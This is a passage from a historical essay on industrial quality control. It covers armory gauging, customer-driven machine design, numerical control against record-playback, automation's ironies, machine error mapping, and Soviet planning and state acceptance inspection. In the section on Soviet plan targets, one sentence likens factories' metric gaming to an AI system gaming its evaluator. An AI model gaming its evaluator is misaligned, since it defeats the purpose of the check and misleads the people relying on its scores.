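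A private contractor bore the cost of rejects itself. Richard Lawrence, a partner in the Vermont gunmakers Robbins and Lawrence, recalled that the firm reckoned on losing about 38 percent on government rifles to bad material and workmanship. According to his account, which Alexander quotes in *Tool of the Month*, the California gold rush then created a great demand for guns, and the firm sold all the second-quality work that government inspection had kept from the army, mixed with good parts, at the full government price. Lawrence believed these sales saved the company from financial disaster.

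Inspectors also rejected parts that would have worked. During the First World War, the chief inspector at a rifle factory in Eddystone, Pennsylvania, kept a rifle made entirely of rejected parts that had done well on the test range. At Springfield, specialists spent nearly seven years designing gauges from the official drawings of the army's standard pistol. When they tried the gauges in 1932 on parts made by Colt, the pistol's manufacturer, the parts did not fit. The Ordnance Department, which bought the army's weapons, had the gauges remade to fit the pistol.

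Changing a standard to suit the product would normally defeat the purpose of inspection, but these pistols already worked well, and rejecting the parts would have cost more than new gauges. The gauges could show only that the pistols did not match the drawings. Experience of firing the pistols was needed to show that the drawings were the problem.

### The buyer's say in the design

A customer who uses a machine every day may find out whether its design is good, which a gauge cannot show. The historian John K. Brown, in *Product Design Choices in American Capital Goods Industries, 1850-1925*, shows that such customers strongly influenced what toolmakers built. He finds that the leading builders usually adapted machines for particular buyers but used standard parts wherever they could, whereas Rosenberg had described capital goods makers as "engaged in custom work".

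Building machines to suit individual customers was expensive. William Sellers of Philadelphia patented a machine for cutting threads on bolts in 1855, and by 1859 he had reduced the cost of each from $771 to $352 by building it to one design. Within a decade of the patent he was making screw machines in five sizes because customers had different needs, and he built many of his other products to order. Brown and Sharpe told its salesmen in 1905 that it wanted to sell only standard designs, but when orders slumped in the 1920s, car companies could insist on special machines. Toolmakers listened to customers most when business was bad, and the quality of the customers' ideas had little to do with it.

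Customers also made design mistakes. From the 1860s, many large railways stopped buying locomotive builders' standard models and had their chief mechanics design engines instead. The mechanics wanted engines that were cheaper to run, but Brown argues that they also wanted to make their names as inventors. Some of the designs failed, and the mechanics could send those engines to remote places where few colleagues would see them. The builders had to pay for new drawings and patterns without knowing whether anyone would order the engine again.

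This limited the damage from a bad design, which usually stayed on the railway that had asked for it, whereas a mistake in a standard model would have reached every buyer. Builders added the successful ideas to the standard models they sold to more cautious customers.

The errors that customers caught are harder to quantify than what Sellers saved by standardising. The best evidence comes from stationary steam engines, which powered factories. In the 1880s builders with strict standard designs drove many less organised competitors out of business. But of five such builders that Brown names, only Westinghouse was still in the engine business in 1920, by which time turbines, diesels and electric motors had changed the market. Several firms that made engines to order survived by developing other products. Brown suggests that the standardisers lost touch with new techniques and their customers'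 needs, though he accepts that no single cause explains their failure. Five firms are too few to settle the question, and some of the survivors may have lasted because they already made many other things.

Custom work was easiest to justify where running costs mattered far more than the purchase price. A locomotive lasted 25 years or more, so a design that pulled more freight could repay its extra cost many times over. For a small workshop engine, a standard model was usually good enough.

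Most buyers of machine tools and locomotives were also engineers, or employed them, so they could explain what was wrong in terms the builder could act on. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, finds that this matters in computing too. Rosenberg's account works well in the parts of the industry where the main customer is a technologist, but it fails in the commercial parts, where most of the value has been created, because the supplier and the customer there have different kinds of knowledge. A machinist could tell a toolmaker that a spindle shook under a heavy cut, but a retailer may know only that sales have not improved since the new software arrived, and the software may not be the reason.

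Even an expert buyer needs other suppliers to choose from, and Soviet factories would later lack them. American toolmakers faced rivals who studied their machines. Brown and Sharpe once examined three competing grinding machines and worried about only one, which was heavier and cheaper than its own.

### When the builder is also the customer

Brown and Sharpe used its own machine tools to make sewing machines, which made some improvements easier. Leland knew what his department needed, worked for the same firm as Brown, and could alter the grinding machine himself. AI companies that use their own models to develop new ones have the same advantage. But making sewing-machine parts tested the grinding machine on only one kind of work. Brown and Sharpe also sold its machines to outside customers, who used them for other jobs and could buy from someone else next time.

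Robertson notes that in the late nineteenth century many Cincinnati companies bought a lathe or planer from a reputable maker and then built copies for their own use. They could see whether a copy did their own work, but they never had to persuade an outside buyer to choose it over a competitor's machine.

At Springfield Armory, the builder and the customer were even closer to being one organization. The Ordnance Department ran the armory, set its standards and took its rifles. By about 1855 the department no longer relied on private firms for muskets and rifles. Except during the Civil War, the armory did not have to match another factory's parts until the twentieth century.

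The Springfield Armory kept much the same gauging system from the 1830s until the end of the First World War. In 1867 American toolmakers introduced the micrometer calliper, which let a worker measure to a thousandth of an inch, but Springfield apparently still had none in 1872. A Swedish rifle factory was using gauges with upper and lower limits in the 1890s, when most of Springfield's had neither. Malone and colleagues also found that the armory held many parts to closer limits than the rifle needed, an expense that a paying customer might have objected to.

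The lack of an outside buyer was probably not the only reason. The armory's managers were cautious, and its rifles worked well enough that nobody urgently needed to change the system. The system's weakness became a serious problem in 1917, when the army wanted private factories to make the same rifle and the armory could not tell them how much each part could vary. It had to hire a gauge maker, the Greenfield Tap and Die Company, to work out the tolerances of a rifle that Springfield had been producing for more than a decade. Wartime demands kept Greenfield from finishing, and the new gauges came into use only gradually after 1919.

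## Numerical control: moving the machinist's judgement into a program

When Greenfield's gauge makers tried to work out tolerances for the Springfield rifle, they were putting into numbers what the armory's workers and inspectors knew from practice. After the Second World War, engineers tried to do the same for metal cutting. A numerically controlled (N/C) machine tool follows a coded list of positions and speeds instead of being guided by a machinist's hands. The part programmer who writes the list works in an office and must decide in advance most of what a machinist decides while watching the cut.

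### From drawing to finished part

The programmer starts from a drawing of the part and chooses the cutting tools, the order of the cuts, the speed of the spindle and the feed, which is the rate at which the tool advances through the metal. Next comes the path. A milling cutter with a radius of half an inch has to keep its centre half an inch outside the outline on the drawing, so the programmer calculates a second outline for the centre to follow. One way to handle a curve is to replace it with short straight moves. The gap between a straight move of length *c* and an arc of radius *R* is about

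gap = c² / 8R

On a curve with a ten-inch radius, straight moves can be about 0.28 inches long if they may deviate from the curve by up to a thousandth of an inch, so a full circle needs 223 of them.

Such lists soon become too long to calculate by hand. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history of N/C first published in 1984, describes a wartime milling machine that cut cams by following a tape that specified about 24,000 points. Its designer, George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, had about 1,000 points calculated and built a second machine to fill in the other 23,000.

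The machine tool's control unit reads the tape and signals the motors that drive the slides. Sensors measure where each slide is, and the motors run until the measured position matches the command. Max Schenker of Switzerland received an American patent in 1926 for a lathe run by punched cards. His design measured every position from a fixed base on the machine's frame, so an error in one move did not carry over into the next.

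This feedback measures the slide's position, not the part. If the cutter has worn by two thousandths of an inch, the slide can be exactly where the program specifies while the surface is two thousandths too high. The feedback also misses errors from a casting that springs under the clamp or a frame that has warmed up. A machinist at an ordinary machine notices such problems by sight, sound and feel, measures the part and adjusts the next cut. On most N/C machines the operator could still slow the feed or stop the cut with a control called an override.

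### Recording a machinist

Engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, had another way to make the tape. In their "record-playback" system, which Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated in 1947, an operator machined the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat them to within a thousandth of an inch. The operator could also record the movements of a stylus as it followed a template, a solid pattern of the shape.

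Noble compares N/C with Jacquard's automatic loom, for which someone drew the cloth pattern on graph paper and punched it into cards thread by thread. Record-playback was closer to the reproducing piano, which recorded a pianist's touch as well as the notes. Peaslee pointed out that the tape also captured adjustments a machinist made without thinking. The user could erase mistakes and cut the pauses for measuring.

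However, a recording contains one machinist's response to one piece of metal. If the next casting is harder or the tool more worn, playback repeats corrections that no longer fit. Noble concedes that most designers of both record-playback and N/C wrongly expected operators to have little to do once a tape existed. The two systems differed mainly in how a factory prepared to make each new part. Record-playback required a skilled machinist to cut the part first, which gave the shop a reason to keep such people and train more, while N/C required a programmer to put the skill into words and numbers.

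The motors in GE's system also introduced errors during both recording and playback, and the engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronism. GE sold one complete system and stopped promoting the idea after 1949.

### Noble's argument and the reply

Noble argues that managers and the Air Force, rather than technical or economic merit, decided the contest between record-playback and N/C. His evidence about managers comes largely from GE engineers who recalled the project decades later. Earl Troup told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of feeds, speeds and output, whereas N/C gave that control to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another engineer remembered Bethlehem Steel asking for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were limiting how many rolls they finished a day. GE's labour disputes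 make these memories plausible. The company had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and in 1950 three hundred workers in the division that had developed record-playback walked out over faster work without extra pay.

In an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984), Noble cited a study of metalworking in which direct labour made up about 10 percent of production costs, while 80 percent of engineering effort went into reducing it. He took the mismatch as a sign that firms wanted control as well as savings. The mismatch is suggestive, but automation can also save money by reducing scrap, stocks of spare parts and machine idle time.

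The case about the Air Force is better supported. The Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop N/C, and Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts military spending on development alone at $62 million. *Programmable Automation Industries*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, also credits military procurement programmes with helping to launch the industry. Thomas Edwards, the first Air Force official to monitor the MIT project, argued in 1951 that recording would be much cheaper for machine tools because nobody had to compute the path in thousandths of an inch. His superior, Joseph Columbro, later said that Edwards had convinced him. But the Air Force was already funding MIT's digital computers for air defence, and Edwards eventually left in frustration.

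The main reply to Noble is that jet aircraft needed shapes that no machinist could cut by hand. Manufacturers wanted to mill a wing skin and its stiffening ribs from one solid plate, and some of this work required the machine to move in five ways at once, typically along three lines and around two axes. Nobody can turn five handwheels in exact coordination, so manufacturers couldn't automate these cuts by recording a machinist's movements.

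Noble has three answers. First, he argues that the requirement was a choice, since the Air Force wanted heavily equipped aircraft with small engines and so had to save weight in the structure. Soviet designers used bigger engines instead, and the MiG-19 had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.70, against 0.38 for the American F-86. Second, he estimates that machinists could already do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs. Third, when Lockheed ordered a five-axis machine for wing skins in 1951, the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a proposal for record-playback, in which the stylus would follow a template.

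The Lockheed machine is the best test of the technical reply, and the outcome counts against Noble. A template can supply a path that a hand cannot, so recording was possible in principle, but the builders soon converted the machine to run on tapes prepared by computer. By then computed tapes also had most of the funding, so the conversion does not prove that recording could not have worked.

Another difficulty for Noble's explanation is that, by his own figures, Fujitsu Fanuc alone produced more N/C machines designed for the commercial market in 1973 than all American builders combined. Civilian firms evidently found cheap, simple N/C worth buying, even if the technology had begun as a military project. A specialist in N/C also wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's explanation did not work for the tool and die industry, which supplies machine-tool builders. In aircraft manufacturing,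 computed paths would probably have beaten record-playback whatever managers wanted. For ordinary workshops, Noble shows that powerful people disliked record-playback for reasons besides its performance, but nobody tested it by developing it with equal funding.

### Scrap, downtime and who wrote the programs

The first Air Force machines reached contractors' factories in 1958. In 1959 they were out of action about 80 percent of the time, partly because electronics designed in laboratories failed on hot, dirty, vibrating factory floors, and partly because the contractors could not prepare tapes fast enough. Programming errors damaged machines as well as parts.

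The Air Force subsidised the machines and made N/C a condition of doing business with it, so contractors kept machines they might have sent back had they been spending their own money. Firms outside the defence industry had less protection when they bought N/C machines. In 1972 the Numerical Control Society estimated that half the N/C machines in use were not satisfying the managers who had bought them.

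Noble draws on several surveys of how factories divided the work. Earl Lundgren studied seven Midwestern firms, each with at least three N/C machines, and reported in 1969 that management in every one intended to move as much planning as possible from the shop floor to the office. In a 1978 study of about two dozen firms, MIT researchers saw "a definite thrust toward deskilling", although some managers resisted it because they feared damage to expensive machines. In Britain, Erik Christenson found in 1968 that machinists had kept control of automatic machines only where they still set the machines by hand or recorded the work themselves. He found only six record-playback machines in use.

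These surveys are better evidence of what managers intended than of how well the arrangement worked. Several firms, including Boeing and the lathe maker Warner and Swasey, later raised the grade and pay of N/C operators after finding that good parts depended on them. These reversals are consistent with what *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (1990) suggests, that the deskilling thesis may project short-term trends too far into the future.

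The most detailed record of results comes from GE's aircraft-engine works in Lynn, Massachusetts. GE set the pay of N/C lathe operators two grades below that of conventional lathe operators because it assumed the tape did the skilled work. According to Noble, however, a program for a new part had more than a 90 percent chance of containing an error when operators first tried it, and the programmers had little or no machining experience. Because the pay was low, the jobs went mainly to new employees, who moved to better-paid work as soon as they could and never learned to run the machines properly.

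Managers judged machine use by "tape time", the share of time a machine ran under its program, and wanted it to reach 80 percent. An operator who interrupted the program to save a part therefore lowered the figure. Some operators learned to satisfy the time-study experts by running a rough-cutting program on a finishing job, which stretched twenty minutes' work to an hour and a half. Others stopped intervening and let the scrap pile up. A 28-day strike in 1965 won the operators the higher grade, but the department remained the bottleneck in engine production.

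In 1968 GE began planning an experiment called the Pilot Program. In it, 21 operators ran seven numerically controlled lathes without a foreman and received a 10 percent bonus. They could test new program tapes, suggest corrections, inspect the first piece of each batch and do minor repairs. During a 101-day strike that began in 1969, supervisors ran the machines, and the returning operators found a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts that needed reworking. From June 1970 the group also did its own scheduling and paperwork. Noble reports that output and machine use rose immediately and losses fell, and the program's manager calculated a net saving of $190,000.

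GE's management told the union in July 1972 that it saw no significant fall in labour costs and no improvement in machine use. A General Motors executive who had visited in June reported less scrap and better use of the machines, but noted that GE had no firm baseline and had changed many of its products. The experiment also combined extra pay, freedom from foremen and control over the programs, so we cannot tell how much the operators' judgement contributed on its own. The heap of faulty parts after the strike is cruder evidence, but it shows that the program and a supervisor were a poor substitute for a practised operator.

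### Bainbridge's argument, tested on the machinist

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this sort of trouble might get worse as automation improves. A designer who considers people unreliable automates every task he can specify. The operator does whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and takes over when the automatic system fails. Something is usually wrong with the process then, so the operator needs more skill than average.

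Yet skill fades without use. Experienced operators adjust a process in a few smooth moves, while beginners overshoot and correct, and Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing, which operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour early to get. Careful watching doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would not have.

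Bainbridge was writing about aircraft cockpits and process plants, such as chemical works, where the process continues while the operator thinks. The machine shop is an easier case because a machinist can usually press the stop button, although a tool can hit the workpiece before anyone reacts. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

The claim that people keep the hardest cases holds up well in numerical control. John Glavin ran a $300,000 boring mill for Westinghouse in Pennsylvania and described the job to his union's newspaper in 1967. One tape with 80 positions skipped from the 39th to the 41st, so he put in the missing one himself instead of waiting two hours for a new tape. Another time, the program moved the table sideways while a two-inch drill was still seven inches deep in a hole. The drill flew fifty feet and knocked off his helper's hat.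 After that, Glavin taught himself to read the tapes, although management held that operators did not need to.

These cases give less support to the claim that practice fades. The early machines failed so often that their operators had plenty of practice, and many had learned on conventional machines. A Boeing machinist who moved to an N/C mill said "I feel like my head's asleep", but he was describing boredom, and nobody measured whether he had become worse at the work. GE's trouble at Lynn came from rapid turnover as well as from the design of the job. By Bainbridge's argument, the loss should appear later, once the machines rarely need help and the operators have never cut a part by hand. She therefore thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training.

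She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she would also train people in general problem-solving. GE eventually promoted machinists to programming jobs at Lynn. Programmers now made the decisions, so the machinists could apply their knowledge there, but the next generation of programmers would need somewhere else to learn how metal behaves.

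### Measuring a machine's errors and subtracting them

Much of the machinist's judgement dealt with conditions that varied from part to part. Errors that repeat are easier to correct with software. In the 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards used software to correct such errors in a coordinate measuring machine, which moves a probe around an object and records the positions of points on its surface.

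Builders had previously sought accuracy by making the guiding surfaces as close to perfect as possible, and toolmakers had long relied on hand scraping to do this. Even a good slide has six kinds of error. It can travel the wrong distance, stray sideways or vertically, and rotate slightly about any of three axes. Three slides therefore have eighteen errors, plus any error in the angles between them.

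*Three Dimensional Metrology* recounts that the bureau chose the Moore M5Z, which was already among the most accurate machines available. A worse machine would have had more error, but much of it would probably have been random. The M5Z returned to the same horizontal position to within about 25 nanometres, or a millionth of an inch. The team measured its errors at points five centimetres apart throughout its working space, stored them in a table and had a computer subtract them. The table could hold a different correction for every point, unlike Maudslay's slanted bar, which spread one correction evenly along a screw.

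The algebra shows what subtraction can achieve. At a given point, let *m* be the machine's repeatable error, *r* the random error in a single reading, and *b* the error of the standard that the team uses to make the map. Averaging many readings gives a map entry of m + r̄ − b, where r̄ is the average random error, which shrinks as the number of readings grows. Subtracting the entry from a later reading leaves

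(m + r) − (m + r̄ − b) = r − r̄ + b

The map removes all of the repeatable error, however large. The random error in each new reading remains, because nobody could have known it when making the map, and so does the full error of the standard. Suppose the machine is out by 2,000 nanometres and its readings scatter by 25. With a perfect standard, only the scatter and a little uncertainty from the averaging remain after correction. If the standard is out by 100 nanometres, every corrected reading is also out by about 100, and repeating the measurement will not reveal it.

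This is why the bureau needed a standard of length from outside the machine. It added laser interferometers, which measure movement in wavelengths of light, and used them as the machine's scales. The M5Z's lead screw was one of the most accurate in the world, but it now served only to move the machine, not to measure the movement. If the team had used the screw as its own standard, *b* would have equalled *m*, and the map would have shown no error to correct.

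Alkan Donmez applied the idea to a lathe at the bureau for a 1985 doctoral thesis, which Slocum (1994), in *Mapping geometric and thermal errors in a turning center*, summarises. A lathe heats up as it works, and its parts expand. At any one position this looks like drift, but Donmez found that the temperature of one bearing could predict how far the carriage would be out. Measuring the temperature turned an apparently changing error into a repeatable one. Averaging the sizes of the errors in his five cutting tests gives these results:

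| Error in the finished part | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter (millionths of an inch) | 1,416 | 346 |
| Length (millionths of an inch) | 3,418 | 266 |
| Taper (millionths of a radian) | 58 | 20 |
| Squareness (millionths of a radian) | 45 | 37 |

Length improved most because heat had affected it most. Squareness hardly improved on average, and in one test the correction made it more than four times worse. Slocum says that machines with sliding or rolling contact can usually be improved about tenfold at most, after which random scatter dominates. The measurements also contained a small ripple that repeated ten times per turn of the screw, and Slocum asks whether it came from the screw or from the measuring system. A map would subtract the ripple in either case, so if it came from the measuring system, the correction would add an error that the lathe never had.

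Manufacturers adopted error maps within a few years, and nearly all coordinate measuring machines came to use them. Accuracy became cheaper because a builder no longer had to make a machine geometrically perfect as well as repeatable. The bureau still checked for errors that its map had missed. It measured the same plate of steel balls in several orientations, which separated the plate's errors from the machine's because only the plate's errors turned with it.

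## Soviet capital goods: machines for making machines without buyers who could refuse

The National Bureau of Standards could check its measuring machine against wavelengths of light, but there is no such standard for whether a lathe suits the factory that uses it. American toolmakers learned whether their machines were suitable from customers who could buy elsewhere. The Soviet Union also used machine tools to build machine tools, on a very large scale, but most of its customers had to take the machines they were sent.

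### Fel'dman's model

The Soviet economist Grigory Fel'dman put this loop into equations in *National Income and Its Growth*, written in 1928. He divided the economy into two sectors. One makes consumer goods and replaces its own worn-out equipment, so it could maintain the same output indefinitely. The other makes the extra capital goods that either sector needs to grow. The sectors cannot swap equipment because, for example, a weaving loom cannot be used to build a rolling mill.

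In one of Fel'dman's examples, consumer industry has 4.7 times as much capital as the machine-making sector. If consumer industry takes every new machine, consumption can grow by 20 percent that year. But the ratio then rises to about 5.65 while the machine-making sector stays the same size, so that sector can't support another 20 percent increase without using up its own capital.

Economists in the West took notice of the model after Evsey Domar rediscovered it in 1957, according to *Domar, the West and Russian economics*. A simplified version, close to the one in *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), needs only two numbers. *L* is the share of new capital goods that goes back into the capital-goods sector, and *v* is the number of units of capital that yield one unit of output a year. If labour is plentiful and nothing wears out, the sector's yearly growth is

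growth = L / v

Suppose the sector has 300 units of capital and *v* is 3, so it makes 100 new units in the first year. If *L* is 0.3, it keeps 30 of them and grows by 10 percent a year. If *L* is 0.6, it keeps 60 and grows by 20 percent, but consumer industry gets 40 new units in the first year instead of 70. The faster plan's yearly supply to consumer industry overtakes the slower plan's in the eighth year, and its cumulative supply does so in the twelfth. Fel'dman thought that making machines for their own sake was "conceivable in a socialist economy only if it is temporary".

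The formula assumes that every new machine works. If a fifth of them are unusable (an invented figure), the sector that keeps 30 units gains only 24, and the one that keeps 60 gains only 48.

| | L = 0.3 | L = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, all machines usable | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly growth, a fifth unusable | 8% | 16% |
| Size after ten years, all usable (start = 100) | 259 | 619 |
| Size after ten years, a fifth unusable | 216 | 441 |

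After ten years, the slower sector is 17 percent smaller than it would have been with good machines, and the faster one is 29 percent smaller. The faster sector loses more because it reinvests more of its own faulty output. Statisticians who counted every machine as capital would see *v* rise gradually from 3 towards 3.75, but they could not tell whether the machines were bad or the factories were using good ones badly.

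Fel'dman did care about *v*. The introduction to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* notes that he urged policy makers to get more out of existing capital until they could shift the balance towards machine-making. The encyclopedia entry *Feldman, Grigory Alexandrovich* says that factories could do this by working several shifts, and that the model left out likely shortages of food, foreign exchange and skilled labour.

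### What the plan counted

An annual plan set each Soviet factory's output. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly*, used formerly secret files to study how the Soviet army bought weapons under Stalin. Factories had to produce a certain value in roubles, at fixed prices and to a written specification. Managers could therefore save effort most easily by cutting quality where the buyer would not notice on delivery.

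Planners also used other units. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) lists that year's plan for steel in tonnes, excavators and robots by number, tractors by total horsepower, and machine tools in roubles. A target in tonnes encourages factories to make heavy products, a target in numbers simple ones, and a target in roubles expensive ones. An AI system that games its evaluator exploits the same kind of gap between a score and its purpose.

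Hidden price rises and padding made the rouble figures for machinery so unreliable that Western economists built their own indexes. The figures reported against targets for novelty were little more reliable. Civil machine builders reported that 9 percent of their 1987 output was new, against a planned 7.6 percent, but the CIA's *The Soviet Machine-Building Complex* (1988) found that many factories were making minor changes to old models and classifying them as new.

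A spare part adds little to a manufacturer's rouble total, however badly the customer needs it. In May 1988 a Soviet newspaper printed a complaint from an oil-production association in Krasnodar (translated by the US government's translation service, JPRS, 1988). The association's pumps and compressors stood idle because their makers would not repair them or sell it parts. It had fallen short by more than 8.5 million tonnes of oil in a year for lack of parts worth some tens of thousands of roubles. In earlier years the association had sent workers to help one of the manufacturers, the Borets plant in Moscow, meet its plan, and Borets had given it a few parts in return.

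Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted 85 to 90 percent of machinery to match the "world technical level" by the early 1990s. *The Prospects for Modernizing Soviet Industry* (Popper 1990) quotes the deputy director of a machinery research institute on how officials applied this quality target. They compared a machine with the best foreign models on measures such as productivity, weight and power consumption, but not price. If it lagged on any one measure, the factory was forbidden to make it. A cheap, sturdy machine that used slightly more electricity than the best Japanese one would therefore have failed, even if most Soviet factories would have been better off with it.

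### Customers without a choice

Soviet customers usually had only one supplier. They could sue for a refund, but Markevich and Harrison point out that suing was slow and soured relations with a supplier they would still depend on. Because shortages were permanent, customers were also better off with a poor machine than with none.

Many customers had little reason to be choosy anyway. Popper explains that the state had traditionally given factories investment money at no real cost to them, so a manager who accepted a bad machine was not spending the factory's own funds. Managers also had few chances to learn what other machines were available. Factories reported to ministries and took orders from them, and a machine builder and its customer often belonged to different ministries that barely communicated. A law of the late 1980s was supposed to make factories cover their own costs, but ministries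 kept taking money from successful factories to support weak ones.

Soviet output was still large. In 1986 factories made 15,300 industrial robots and metal-cutting machine tools worth 2.9 billion roubles at 1982 prices. But according to Soviet figures that Popper cites, repairing existing equipment took up a quarter of the country's machine tools, six million workers and 20 percent of its iron and steel. If a quarter of the capital in the simplified Fel'dman model were used for repairs instead of making new machines, *v*, the ratio of capital to output, would rise from 3 to 4, and a growth rate of 10 percent would fall to 7.5 percent.

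Poor quality was only one cause of this repair work. Factories also kept machines long past their useful life as a reserve for the rush to meet the plan, and the state generally covered the cost. By 1988, a quarter of the equipment in machine-building was so worn that it needed immediate replacement.

Exports are better evidence that Soviet factories could have done more for their customers at home. Treml (1981), in *The inferior quality of Soviet machinery as reflected in export prices*, found that machinery for domestic use was generally of much lower quality than machinery for export. In the 1970s the state paid manufacturers a supplement for the extra cost of meeting world standards. It ranged from 6 to 95 percent of the domestic price and averaged about 40 percent. The same industry could make better machines when foreign buyers demanded them and the state covered the extra cost. However,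 the supplement reflects the cost of the improvement, not its value to domestic users, some of whom may not have needed it.

### Inspectors who worked for the director

Every factory had a department of technical control, known by its Russian initials as the OTK, and in principle nothing could leave without its approval. But the OTK's staff worked for the factory director, who had to meet the production plan.

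Markevich and Harrison found several cases of directors pressing OTK heads to accept defective goods. Before the Second World War, the head of the OTK at an armament factory refused to pass defective goods without a written order from the director. The director backed down, then sacked him two months later. Another OTK head tried to send the ministry a telegram about pressure from management, but the director stopped it, saying such messages had to go through him. After the war, an OTK head described labelling goods as substandard and then having to accept them on the director's instructions.

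In October 1947 the heads of OTKs in the armament industry met at their ministry and agreed unanimously that their staff should ideally be free of the factory directors' influence. They could have reported to the minister instead, but ministers also had plans to fulfil. When the Red Etna factory missed its 1940 plan, a ministry official blamed the OTK for rejecting everything to be on the safe side. He went through the warehouse himself, labelling goods as serviceable, and the OTK head lost his job. The official may have been right about some of those goods, since an inspector who fears punishment only for passing bad work will reject too much.

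Criminal penalties for managers who shipped bad goods made little difference, because the authorities rarely enforced them. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory received a reprimand for poor quality and, three days later, bonuses for meeting the previous year's plan. Markevich and Harrison still doubt that the OTKs (factory quality-control departments) were useless, because that would make it hard to explain why the state kept them.

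The army had a stronger check, since the defence ministry stationed its own agents in the factories who could reject weapons. It was the most powerful customer in the country, and unlike the OTK it had to use what the factories made. But it could not switch to another supplier, and factories found ways to resist. According to the abstract of *Quantity Versus Quality in the Soviet Market for Weapons*, the two sides eventually reached a compromise that restored quality.

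### State acceptance

In January 1987 Gorbachev's government extended a version of the army's system to civilian industry. It placed independent inspectors in about 1,500 enterprises and called the system *gospriemka*, or state acceptance. A record of the Politburo meeting on 20 November 1986, *Заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986), describes better quality as an integral part of the strategy for faster growth.

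The 1,500 were only 3 percent of Soviet industrial enterprises, but they included many of the largest. In 1987 the CIA estimated that they produced 60 percent of civil machine-building output, and a year later it estimated roughly 80 percent. In those factories the workers and equipment stayed the same while the inspectors' employer changed, so the episode comes close to a natural experiment on inspectors' independence. But the effect of independence is hard to isolate, because the government chose the factories, inspectors' decisions now affected bonuses directly, and other reforms began at about the same time.

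The inspectors rejected an average of 20 percent of the products they checked over the first several months of 1987, according to Soviet press reports that the CIA collected. In some factories nobody had used the written standards for years. One official said the documents for certain products were "literally buried in dust" and untouched for ten years. Workers began to consult the standards, and factories that lacked simple measuring instruments made their own or got them from neighbours. At a machine-tool plant in Lyubertsy, near Moscow, the size of the bonus came to depend on whether a product passed on the first, second or third attempt.

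Industrial output fell in January and February compared with a year earlier. It recovered in March, helped by overtime and hurried repairs to goods that inspectors had rejected, but machinery output remained well below plan.

| Product | Planned growth for 1987 (%) | Actual growth, January to June (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Metal-cutting machine tools | 2.9 | −1.3 |
| Forging and pressing machines | 15.7 | −6.5 |
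| Industrial robots | 13.7 | −3.0 |
| Tractors | 2.0 | −5.5 |
| Crude steel | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Cement | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Machinery output, where the government had concentrated its inspectors, fell short of plan, while steel and cement slightly exceeded their targets. The targets for machine tools and tractors were modest, so overambitious planning cannot fully explain the shortfall. But bad weather and transport problems in January also held back production, and machine builders were trying to replace their own equipment at the same time. The CIA estimated that civil machinery output did not grow over the whole year, against a planned rise of 7.3 percent.

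Workers lost income when their output was rejected, because bonuses made up a large part of their earnings. Gorbachev acknowledged in April that pay at some plants had fallen by 20 to 30 percent. He said the workers were not complaining, but the head of one work brigade wrote an open letter to a minister reporting a 30 percent drop in average earnings and twenty retirements in two months. At a Kazakh instruments plant, employees stopped work after all their truck scales failed inspection. In October, workers at a large bus factory struck for three days over income they were losing to quality control and retooling.

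### How the rejection rate fell

The Soviet government reported 20 percent fewer rejections in the second quarter than in the first. The figures looked far better by autumn, when inspectors refused 0.5 percent by value of the goods submitted in September and 0.3 percent in October, according to statistics in JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988). The ministry that made machine tools did significantly worse than average.

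These percentages can't be compared with the 20 percent from early in the year, which came from press reports and may have counted items instead of roubles. They also show little about what happened to the goods after rejection. Inspectors turned back goods worth 53 million roubles in September alone, but definitively rejected only 45 million roubles' worth from January to October. Most of what they turned back must have passed later, after some factories repaired the faults and others bypassed the inspectors.

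The CIA's 1987 paper describes many of these methods. One enterprise delayed its checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. A Ukrainian machine-tool factory hid the specifications so that nobody could test against them. At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors left and delivered the output straight to customers. Another plant sent the same defective scales to an inspector four times in one day, until the inspector gave in. A director at a machine-building plant reused old acceptance stamps on rejected goods.

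Other concessions were official. A Kazakh instrument plant won a five-month exemption, and a television factory persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they would report. By early June an instrument plant near Moscow had obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents, so that work that had previously been substandard now passed. These stories come from the Soviet press, which printed them because they were scandalous, and nobody can calculate from them how much of the fall in rejections was real.

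The government had a strong reason to give way, because Gorbachev's plan to modernise industry depended on new machinery and the inspectors were holding some of it back. In 1987 the CIA could not tell whether Moscow had quietly decided to relax the standards or whether factories had gradually weakened the system, but its 1988 paper reported that equipment deliveries fell sharply and that Moscow "was forced to relax some of the standards". The leadership still supported the system in public and planned to extend it to another 727 enterprises in January 1988.

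### Bad parts and missing competitors

Independent inspection had the most direct effect on careless work on the factory floor, but a Communist Party journal estimated in 1987 that workers caused only 20 percent of quality problems. It attributed the other 80 percent to the way managers organised production and quality control.

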